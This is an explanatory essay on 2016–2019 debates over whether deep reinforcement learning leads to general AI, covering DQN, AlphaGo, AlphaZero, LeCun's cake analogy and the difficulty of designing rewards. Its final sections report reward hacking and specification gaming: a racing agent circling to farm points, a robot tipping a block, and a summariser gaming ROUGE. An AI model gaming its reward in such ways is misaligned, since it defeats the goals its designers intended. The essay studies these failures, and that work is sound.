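# Doubts about deep reinforcement learning as a path to general AI, 2016–2019

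## Deep reinforcement learning and the claim that it leads to general intelligence

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In deep RL, a neural network chooses the system's actions or estimates how much reward they will bring. Deep RL became prominent between 2013 and 2016, when DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, used it to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and later combined it with other techniques to beat one of the world's best Go players. Some of the researchers behind those results expected the same approach to lead to general AI, a system that can do any task a person can. From 2016 to 2019, various critics, including some who worked on deep RL, doubted this.

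### The loop of observation, action and reward

A reinforcement learning problem has two parts, an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number, and picks an action. The action changes the environment, and the agent then receives a new observation and reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right. In an Atari game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick position with or without the button pressed, and the reward is the change in score.

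The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is its policy. In deep RL the policy is usually a neural network, so learning means adjusting the network's weights. One complete attempt at the task, from start to finish, is a rollout (or episode), and the sum of the rewards over a rollout is the return. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text from the AI company, gives an intuitive reason for this (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one: without a discount, the sum over an endless future may not converge. Training then searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

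$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\tau$ is a rollout, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all rollouts the policy might produce, since both the policy and the environment can be random.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), the *Nature* paper on DeepMind's Atari agent, set the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99 and had the agent choose an action fifteen times a second, so a reward seven seconds away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for roughly one ten-thousandth as much.

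Learning from reward is harder for a neural network than learning from labelled examples, and the researchers who made it work were the first to say so. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper on the same agent, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) listed the obstacles. The reward is often sparse, noisy and delayed, sometimes by thousands of steps. Successive observations closely resemble one another, whereas most deep learning methods assume independent samples. The data also change during training, because an agent that changes its behaviour changes what it sees.

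### Learning values and learning policies

The Atari agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, learns by a method from 1989 called Q-learning. The quantity *Q(s, a)* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It does not know them, but they must satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. DQN turns the condition into an error to minimise:

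$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^{-})-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^{2}\right]$$

The last term is the network's current estimate, with weights $\theta$. The terms before it form a target, which combines the reward received with the estimated value of the next situation *s′*. Each update moves the estimate a little towards the target. When the ball in Breakout knocks out a brick, the estimate for the moment just before rises first, then the one for the moment before that, and so on back to the paddle movement that hit the ball.

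Training is difficult because the network supplies part of its own target, and earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often diverged. Mnih and colleagues addressed this in two ways in the 2015 agent. They stored the last million frames of play and trained on random samples of them ("experience replay"), which broke up the runs of near-identical observations. They also computed the targets with an older copy of the network, whose weights $\theta^{-}$ they updated only at intervals. To make the agent explore, they had it act entirely at random at first and reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

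Policy gradient methods skip the detour through values and adjust the policy directly. In the form that David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on RL, taught in 2016, the rule is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

The first factor is the direction in which to change the weights so that action *a* becomes more likely in situation *s*. The second is the return that follows the action under the current policy. The agent plays for a while, estimates that return from the rewards it collected (or with a second trained network), and makes each action more likely in proportion to the return. A poor move in a winning game gets credit along with the good ones, and the agent can tell them apart only by averaging over many rollouts. The method suits robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint, because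 it avoids the search for the best action that Q-learning requires at every step. That search is easy with 18 joystick positions but hard with infinitely many combinations of forces.

These forms of Q-learning and policy gradients are model-free, which means the agent learns from experience without building or using a model of how its environment works.

### Two test beds

Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from two families of simulated tasks. One is the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which is built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Every game has the same interface: a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, 18 actions, and the change in score as the reward. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed, which makes very long training practical.

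Bellemare and colleagues were explicitly pursuing general AI. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting and made by outsiders, so that experimenters could not shape the test to fit their method. To guard against tuning, they also proposed that researchers settle a method's design on a few training games and only then run it on unseen ones. They used 5 games for training and 50 for testing. The test games are unseen only in the sense that researchers do not adjust the method's settings for them. The agent still learns each one by playing it, for 5,000 episodes in their experiments, before researchers measure its score.

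The other family uses MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), a program that simulates bodies with joints. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), its makers intended it for controllers that plan with a model, and deep RL researchers began using it for locomotion in 2015. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling; Walker2d has two legs, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat, jointed runner. The reward is mostly for forward speed, so unlike many Atari games, these tasks give the agent some feedback at nearly every step. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) collected 31 continuous control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to locomotion with many joints, because the lack of a common standard made progress hard to measure. Researchers still use versions of the MuJoCo tasks,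 and *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes 20 of them in its evaluation.

### Why DQN and AlphaGo persuaded people

The 2013 version of DQN played seven Atari games, beating all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. By 2015, Mnih and colleagues had results for 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier RL methods on 43 of them and, on a scale where random play scores zero, reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. The agent received only the pixels, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball could destroy many bricks without returning to the paddle. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a post for the general public, DeepMind researchers Kumaran and Hassabis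 (2015) called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent".

Only the algorithm was general. Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and settings for every game, having chosen the settings on five of them, but they trained a new network for each game, so the network that played Breakout had not been trained on Pong. Each network trained on 50 million frames, about 38 days of play, while the human tester had about two hours of practice per game. They disclosed all of this, and it mattered little for the paper's purpose, because a few years earlier no single method had learned so many games from pixels.

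Go was the more famous success. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that their program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion five games to none, a feat many had thought at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

AlphaGo is weaker evidence than DQN that a system can learn from reward alone. Silver and colleagues first trained its networks to imitate human expert games, then used RL to improve them through self-play. They combined the networks with a search through possible continuations, which relied on rules of Go supplied by the programmers. Learning from reward still contributed a great deal to AlphaGo's strength.

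### "AI = RL + DL"

Silver's 2016 *Tutorial: Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains the shortest statement of the optimists' claim. On a slide headed "AI = RL + DL" (DL stands for deep learning), Silver wrote, "We seek a single agent which can solve any human-level task". According to the slide, RL defines the objective, deep learning gives the mechanism, and together they make general intelligence. The two preceding slides present RL as a general-purpose framework for making decisions, which applies to any agent that acts and whose success a single number can measure. They present deep learning as a general-purpose framework for representation, in which a network is given an objective and learns from raw data whatever internal description of the world the objective requires. On this argument, a general way of stating problems and a general way of solving them are together enough, in principle,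 for general intelligence.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, 2016), a June post on DeepMind's website, turned the slogan into a company goal of building artificial agents with human-level performance and generality. The agents were to learn "solely from rewards or punishments" and to construct their own knowledge from raw inputs, without hand-engineered features. In support, the post lists results on Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots that play soccer or run a slalom, poker and Go. There was similar enthusiasm outside DeepMind's own publicity. Silver, Singh and colleagues wrote of a "paradigm shift" in progress in their announcement of a workshop held the same year, also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

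The argument does not show that an agent can learn a task in a reasonable time from a reward that expresses it. The objective may require a rich description of the world but give the network very little help in finding one. DeepMind's researchers knew this was an open question. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford that credit Volodymyr Mnih, the first author of the DQN papers, include the question of whether "a noisy, sparse, and delayed reward signal" is sufficient for training deep networks. It turned out to be sufficient for dozens of Atari games, and the slogan extended that result to every task a person can do.

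### Three claims inside the slogan

People often group together three different beliefs about RL and general AI, and the later history is hard to understand without distinguishing them.

The from-scratch claim is that reward can train a general agent starting from random weights, with the agent developing perception, memory, planning and knowledge of the world because they help it collect reward. This is the literal meaning of "solely from rewards or punishments", and it was the critics' main target.

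The last-stage claim is the much more modest one that reward is useful for improving a system that has already learned most of what it knows in some other way. AlphaGo, which started by learning from human games, fits this description fairly well, and so do today's language models. Their first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. RL comes later, for instance as RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or code. A critic could reject the from-scratch claim and accept this one without contradiction. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, did roughly that in 2016 when he compared intelligence to a cake on which RL was only the cherry.

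The goal claim is about the finished system rather than its training. It holds that a general AI will be an agent that pursues goals rather than, for example, a program that only answers questions. Silver assumes this when he refers to "a single agent". Yet a system could learn nearly all its abilities by predicting text and still pursue goals once people gave it tools and a task, and an agent trained only on reward could remain as narrow as one that only plays Breakout. How well reward trains a network is therefore weak evidence about whether general AI will be an agent.

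### When a doubt counts as a prediction

A criticism of deep RL in 2016 could be accurate without being a prediction. DQN's inventors had themselves published the fact that it needed 38 days of play per game. To turn that fact into a prediction, a critic had to add a claim that optimists would have denied and that later events could have shown to be false. The critic could claim, for example, that better algorithms and more computation would not close the gap with people, or that some other kind of training would produce general abilities first. "These systems do not really understand the game" could not be tested this way unless the critic named something that a system without understanding would be unable to do.

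An earlier prediction about the limits of RL had already failed. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned backgammon through RL and self-play, using a small neural network, and reached a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. As Mnih and colleagues recalled in their 2013 paper, many researchers concluded that the approach worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore a wide range of positions. That belief implied that similar methods would keep failing elsewhere. It was supported by good evidence and a plausible mechanism, and it lasted about two decades until DQN showed it was wrong.

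## LeCun's argument that rewards teach too little

Yann LeCun objected to the from-scratch claim because he doubted that rewards, each a single number, could carry enough information to set the millions of weights in a large network. He made the point with his cake comparison in December 2016 at NIPS, the main annual conference on neural networks. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports that he compared unsupervised learning to the bulk of the cake and supervised learning to the icing, and said that "the cherry on the cake is reinforcement learning". Supervised learning means learning from examples that people have labelled. LeCun used "unsupervised learning" to mean predicting hidden parts of the data from the visible parts, with no human labels.

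### Counting the bits

In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, LeCun wrote that the number of examples needed to train a large network depends on how much information the network has to predict for each example. If it has to predict more for each one, the same number of examples can train a larger network.

He then estimated, in bits, how much information each kind of learning supplies. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

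| Kind of learning | What the network predicts | Information per example | Part of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | A single reward, given once in a while | A few bits, for some examples only | Cherry |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits | Icing |
| Unsupervised (predictive) | Any hidden part of the input, such as future video frames | Millions of bits | Sponge |

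LeCun gave no derivation, but the figures are easy to reconstruct. Choosing one label out of 1,000 categories takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, takes about 1.6 million. A win or a loss is worth one bit at most, and much less when the result is nearly certain. For an agent that wins with probability *p*, the average information in a result is

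$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An agent that wins one game in a thousand gets an average of about 0.011 bits of information from each result. Rewards therefore provide the least information early in training on a hard task, when the agent has the most to learn.

LeCun concluded that most learning must consist of predicting raw input, because that input contains almost all the available information. To support this, he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the adjustable connections between its cells, and a person lives for only about $10^{9}$ seconds. That leaves about $10^{5}$ synapses to set per second of life, and Hinton argued that only the senses supply constraints at that rate. One bit of reward every second for life would give only $10^{9}$ bits, or one for every hundred thousand synapses.

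LeCun qualified his largest number: "But these are unreliable bits!" The future is uncertain, so much of the detail in the next video frame is unpredictable. A network trained to minimise its average error predicts the mean of all plausible futures, which looks like a blur. Neighbouring pixels also largely repeat one another, so the size of a frame in bits overstates what a network can learn from it.

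The premise about network size is also open to doubt, partly because of something LeCun himself later said. In the 2019 *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the most surprising fact in deep learning was that gigantic networks learn well from relatively little data, although textbooks had warned against having more parameters than examples. If so, a network does not need a separate piece of information for every weight. A brain may not either, and it also inherits some of its structure. LeCun treated how much prior structure animals need as an open question in a November 2017 lecture, according to Vodrahalli's (2017) notes in *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*. Hinton's count makes it plausible that people learn mostly from perception, but does not prove it. The comparison between the kinds of learning is better supported. A sparse reward rules out very few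 of the policies an agent might have, so an agent with nothing else to learn from will need a great many trials.

### An agent with a model of the world

LeCun headed one slide "Not a jab at RL (we do RL at FAIR)". FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, had just won a competition for agents that play the shooting game Doom. On the same slide, he wrote that model-free RL works in games but doesn't really work in the real world. In the 2017 lecture, he explained that this is because a computer can run a game faster than real time and play more rounds than all of humanity, while a robot has to act in real time and its mistakes can be fatal.

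Driving became his standard example. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, estimated that most people learn to drive in about 30 hours without an accident, and that a model-free agent would probably need millions of hours and crash many times. The second estimate was not based on an experiment. He exempted chess and Go, which are easy to simulate and let players see the full state of the game.

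LeCun's alternative was an agent with five parts: perception, a world model, an actor, a critic and an objective. Perception estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes actions, and the world model predicts what the agent would observe after each one. The objective defines the cost of a situation, and the critic estimates the long-term cost of each predicted situation. The agent then takes the action with the lowest estimate. The world model can learn from everything the agent observes, whether or not a reward follows. He credited the idea of trying things "in your head before acting" to Dyna, a 1991 design by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL.

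Like Silver, LeCun expected general AI to be an agent, but he had doubts about how the agent would acquire its knowledge. He planned an objective with two parts, a fixed safeguard that he called the instinct and a trainable part that would learn the values of human trainers.

The design had a known weakness. According to Vodrahalli's notes on the 2017 lecture, someone asked whether predictive models could improve RL, and LeCun answered that model-based methods are harder to apply than model-free ones. An inaccurate model leaves an error that the agent cannot remove, and nobody had yet solved this problem.

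### From "unsupervised" to "self-supervised"

In February 2019, at a chip design conference in San Francisco, LeCun renamed the bulk of the cake "self-supervised learning", but his argument stayed the same. He and his colleague Ishan Misra explained in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that "unsupervised" wrongly suggests the system gets no supervision, when it gets far more feedback from the data than labels or rewards provide. For instance, a network can predict the last two frames of a six-frame video clip from the first four and then check its answer. LeCun told TechTalks, in *Self-supervised learning* (2020), that the algorithms resemble supervised learning and amount to "learning to fill in the blanks".

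In his paper for the 2019 conference, LeCun also predicted that future deep learning systems would learn largely by self-supervision, and that they would be much larger than those of the day because the supply of raw video was essentially unlimited.

### A cake with more cherries

DeepMind researchers jokingly answered the cake slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, to make the point that an agent can have many rewards. DeepMind had already built such an agent, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), which was published a month before the NIPS talk. The paper began from nearly the same complaint as LeCun's, that rewards are often rare while the stream of observations is full of other things to learn.

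Their agent, UNREAL, was a standard deep RL agent with three extra training tasks. For the first, they divided the screen into a grid of 400 cells and trained the network to find, for each cell, the actions that would change its pixels most. For the second, the network looked at three recent frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The third was extra practice at estimating values from stored experience. UNREAL learned the 400 pixel-changing policies only to train the network layers it also used to choose its actions, and never followed those policies when playing.

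UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, compared with 54% for the same agent without the extra tasks. It matched the plain agent's best performance about ten times faster. This is good evidence for LeCun's argument, because both agents used the same algorithm to learn from the game's reward, and most of UNREAL's additional training signal came from the screen.

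Another of their results suggests that a training signal with more bits may teach an agent less if those bits are irrelevant to reward. Jaderberg and colleagues compared different extra tasks on three maze levels. Reconstructing the whole input image, which asks for the most information, sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than having no extra task. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. They attributed the problem with reconstruction to the network focusing on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that bring reward are rarely in view.

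Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the cherry-covered cake again at NIPS 2017 and proposed another source of rewards, which the cherries represented. He and co-workers, mostly at OpenAI, had published the method that July in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). If a hockey player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net, a standard RL algorithm registers a failure and learns almost nothing. Hindsight Experience Replay stores the attempt a second time as a success, with the puck's final position as the target. Because the network receives the goal as part of its input, it gradually learns to reach many different goals, including the ones people set.

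Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy problem. The agent sees a string of zeros and ones, flips one digit at a time, and gets a reward of −1 at every step until the string matches a random target. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent that explores at random will practically never succeed. DQN alone solved the problem for strings of up to 13 digits, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50. The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using a reward that depended only on success or failure, although for lifting, the researchers at first had to start half the attempts with the object already in the gripper.

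The additional information again comes from observation. The final string of 50 digits shows the agent which goal its actions reached, while the reward indicates only that it missed. This is close to what LeCun was recommending, because part of the data serves as the label for the rest. The method works only where a goal is a situation that the agent can recognise afterwards. Treating a lost game of chess as if losing had been the goal does not give a program useful practice at winning.

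AlphaZero seems to contradict LeCun more directly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this successor to AlphaGo started from random weights and learned without human games. It was given only the rules and the result of each game it played against itself. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without losing. A win, draw or loss carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, so the results of all 44 million training games held at most about 70 million bits, as much as 45 raw images of the size used above.

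But the results were only part of what the network learned from. It minimised

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the result of the game, $z$, with the network's prediction, $v$, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of the search's visits that went to each legal move. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. With 30 legal moves, the split of visits can hold up to about 180 bits. The network got such a target for every position, while the result provided 1.6 bits for the whole game.

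Those targets came from the rules of chess, which let the program compute exactly what would follow any move, and from the network's own earlier outputs. In LeCun's terms, AlphaZero had a perfect world model to plan with before it played its first game. Its success shows that an agent can learn a lot from a tiny reward when it can compute the consequences of its actions. A robot in a kitchen has to learn those consequences first, and AlphaZero's success is not evidence that reward could teach them.

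### "Reward is enough"

The most ambitious defence of reward was *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which hypothesised that every ability associated with intelligence serves the single end of collecting as much reward as possible. Its main example is a squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger. To do that well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals that might steal them. Hunger carries no information about nuts or rivals. The squirrel needs these abilities because its surroundings are complicated, and a different reward in the same surroundings would require much the same ones.

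Under the hypothesis, reward drives learning but need not supply most of its content. Silver and Singh's group counted the information an agent uses to predict future observations as part of its knowledge. An agent could do nearly all its learning by prediction and still fit the hypothesis, as long as the predictions helped it collect reward. LeCun's own design, in which a world model serves an objective, fits quite well. Read this way, the hypothesis is compatible with the bit counts.

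"Reward is enough" also leaves LeCun's complaint unanswered. Silver and colleagues defined a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", but did not estimate how much experience it would need. They accepted that learning is impossible without intermediate feedback over a long stream of experience. They also conjectured, more boldly, that an agent able to learn effectively by trial and error would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment, but their leading example was AlphaZero, whose environment is a board with known rules. A course at McGill University presents the paper as a thought experiment, which seems fair.

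In their 2022 reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues challenged a different assumption, that one number can express everything an agent should care about. A reward made of several numbers would carry somewhat more information, but still very little compared with a video frame.

### Prediction won, on text

LeCun's argument was a real prediction, because anyone who held the from-scratch claim would have denied it. He was right on the main point, since today's language models get most of their knowledge by predicting text in pretraining, before any RL. RL from scratch did not produce systems of comparable breadth.

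LeCun was much less accurate about what the systems would predict. *A Path to AI* includes missing words in a list of blanks that a machine with common sense should be able to fill, but the demonstrations were of falling blocks, video up to 50 frames ahead and computer-generated dogs. The technique he called "extremely promising" was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In a 2019 paper, LeCun still expected raw video to be the main source of data and convolutions, an operation typical of image processing, to take up most of the computation. He also mentioned that the transformer, the design later used in language models, was increasingly popular for translation and other language tasks.

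In a 2021 Meta AI post, LeCun and Misra explained why text came first. A vocabulary is finite, so when a missing word could be "lion" or "cheetah", a network can give each a probability and score every other word low. The unreliable bits were a harder problem in video because nobody can list all the frames that might come next, and LeCun and Misra conceded that researchers did not know how to represent that uncertainty efficiently.

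The bit counts in LeCun's cake analogy don't fit text well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the next token carries at most about 16 bits, which is near the bottom of the range LeCun gave for human labels and far below the millions he gave for prediction. Text compensated because there was so much of it, and because a network could represent its uncertainty exactly by assigning a probability to each possible token. The bit counts correctly ranked prediction above reward, but they would have led a researcher to try video before text.

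LeCun still wants machines to learn from video. In March 2024, he wrote in *Objective-Driven AI* that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities" (LeCun, 2024). In slides from September 2025, he still complained that RL "requires insane amounts of trials", and he wrote that self-supervised learning "works great but..." (LeCun, 2025). He was still calling for machines that understand how the world works and can remember, reason and plan. In his view, language models have shown the power of self-supervised learning, but predicting text is not enough to reach human-level intelligence. In a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that learn intuitive physics from video and plan their actions to fulfil an objective, which is essentially the agent he had drawn in 2016.

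## Designing a reward and escaping local optima

LeCun objected that a reward carries too little information to train a large network. A more practical complaint, from people who trained agents every day, was that they could rarely write down a reward for what they wanted. Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, an AI research group, made this complaint in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a blog post from February 2018. It opens with his earlier Facebook remark that whenever people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

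The 70% was Irpan's impression, not a measurement, and referred to the practical problems people brought to him. He saw no reason why deep RL couldn't work given more time, and wrote that he wouldn't be working on it if he didn't believe in it. He wanted to correct a bias in what researchers publish. Successes make good stories and get published, but the far more common failures don't, so newcomers kept underestimating how hard the field was.

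Some of Irpan's complaints were about how slowly deep RL learned Atari games and how training runs could fail because of an unlucky random seed. He also pointed out that someone with a specific problem usually has a better tool. In 2012, Tassa and colleagues had controlled simulated MuJoCo robots in almost real time, with no training, by planning ahead in the physics simulator. A standard tree search that tried out moves in the Atari emulator beat DQN's scores. Irpan admitted that these comparisons were unfair, because the planners could consult a perfect model of the environment and DQN could not, but this doesn't matter to someone who just wants a working robot. When he looked for deep RL in commercial use, the best examples he could find were two Google projects, one of which reduced the power consumption of data centres.

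### Sparse and shaped rewards

According to Irpan, it is hard to write a reward function that encourages the right behaviour and that an agent can also learn from. An agent receives a sparse reward only when it reaches the goal, while a shaped reward grows as the agent gets closer. Reacher, a MuJoCo task with a two-part arm, uses a shaped reward that depends on the distance between the end of the arm and the target.

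Sparse rewards usually match the designer's goal, but an agent that starts with random actions may never receive one. DQN failed on long strings of digits for this reason.

When a reward is rare, the obvious remedy is to reward something that happens more often along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

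Some invented numbers show why an agent would do this. Suppose circling brings a reward of 1 every 10 steps for ever, while heading for the finish brings a single reward of 20 after 100 steps, when the race ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

$$\text{circling: }\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.99^{10k}=\frac{0.99^{10}}{1-0.99^{10}}\approx 9.5\qquad\qquad\text{finishing: }20\times0.99^{100}\approx 7.3$$

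Circling eventually earns more points than finishing the race, so an agent that learned this task perfectly would never finish. The circling boat would have only 10 points when a rival crossed the line, but it would keep collecting them afterwards.

Changing the discount factor doesn't help either. A lower factor shrinks the distant prize more than the nearby targets, and a higher one makes endless circling more valuable. With $x=\gamma^{10}$, finishing is worth more than circling only when $20x^{9}(1-x)>1$, and the left side never exceeds 0.78. The designer could raise the prize for finishing to 26, but would first have to know about the lagoon.

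Irpan's second well-known example is a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained in 2017 to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over instead, which left the bottom face pointing upwards, well above the table. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) lists requirements that nobody would think to tell a person: the block's top face must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Popov's team eventually got the arm to stack blocks, using a reward with so many terms and coefficients that Irpan guessed it had taken them a long time to design.

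Patching a reward can also expose another flaw. Irpan retold a story from a researcher's talk about a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. The hand was rewarded for driving the nail deeper, and it punched the nail with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. In another story, an agent learning to cross a room kept walking out of bounds because that ended the episode with zero reward, while staying inside mostly brought negative rewards. Irpan had these stories second-hand and hadn't seen the videos, but he found them easy to believe.

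The example closest to today's AI involved text. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained a network to summarise news articles, first on examples and then with RL. The reward was ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. The RL model got the highest ROUGE score of the models they compared, but it produced summaries that broke down into fragments like "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." They ended up using a different model. The RL model had already learned to summarise before RL began, so it did not depend on rewards for much of the learning that LeCun thought they carried too little information to support. A bad reward still led to bad summaries, so Irpan's difficulty applies to the claim about RL as a last stage of training as well as to the claim about RL from scratch.

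### A safe way to add rewards

Researchers had known since the 1990s that extra rewards could make an agent travel in circles. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent on a simulated bicycle a reward for riding towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on every lap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem.

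Their method starts by giving every situation *s* a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$. In a boat race, this could be the distance the boat has covered along the course. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus never changes which policy is best. They also proved the converse: without further knowledge of the environment, a designer has no such guarantee for any bonus of another form. The first half follows from adding up the bonuses over a whole rollout:

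$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the rollout can end, the designer sets the potential of the final situation to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

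In the invented race above, a designer could replace the rewards for targets with a bonus for progress. The boat would gain potential on one half of its lap around the lagoon and lose it on the other half. Finishing would then be worth $7.3-\Phi(s_0)$, more than the $-\Phi(s_0)$ for circling.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves whatever behaviour is optimal under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues called the points in CoastRunners a shaping reward, but they were also the game's own score, and OpenAI had no correct underlying reward to preserve. A bonus of this kind could not have fixed the Salesforce summaries either, because ROUGE itself was the wrong thing to maximise.

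Even with a correct sparse reward, the designer has to find a useful potential. The ideal potential would be the value of each situation under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building rougher potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals.

A poor potential can still waste a lot of training. If Popov's team had used the height of the bottom face as a potential, tipping the block over would have gained nothing in the long run, but the agent would still have received a large bonus at the moment it tipped the block and lost it only gradually over later steps. The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent may never find that policy.

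### The cheetah on its back

Irpan wrote that an agent gets stuck in a local optimum far more often than it exploits a faulty reward. A local optimum is a policy that small changes only make worse, even though a very different policy would earn much more reward. To Irpan, "reward hacking" implied that the agent had found a clever solution that earned more than the one the designer had in mind.

Irpan illustrated this with a run on HalfCheetah, in which the simulated runner learned to move along on its back. He guessed that the agent first found, through random movements, that falling forward earned more than standing still, and so learned to fall forward consistently. In his account, it then discovered that one large push turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more, and it learned to flip every time. From there, wriggling forward upside down would have been easier to learn than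 getting up and running.

In a failed run on Reacher, the network's initial random weights produced nearly the maximum force at every joint, so the arm spun wildly. Stopping it would have taken several unusual actions in a row, and the agent never found that sequence.

These mistakes last because the agent produces its own training data. Once the cheetah always flips, it stops collecting experience of standing up. An agent that explores more will escape some of these traps, but too much random exploration yields mostly useless data. Irpan doubted that anyone would soon find an exploration method that worked in every environment.

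A local optimum and a hacked reward call for different remedies, though they can look equally silly on video. The cheetah would earn more reward if it ran on its feet, so a better learning algorithm should fix the problem. The boat in the lagoon was already earning more than a boat that finished, so the reward itself has to change. Krakovna and colleagues argued that a better algorithm can make a slightly wrong reward more dangerous, because it can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. They added that for someone who develops algorithms, finding the loophole is even a good sign.

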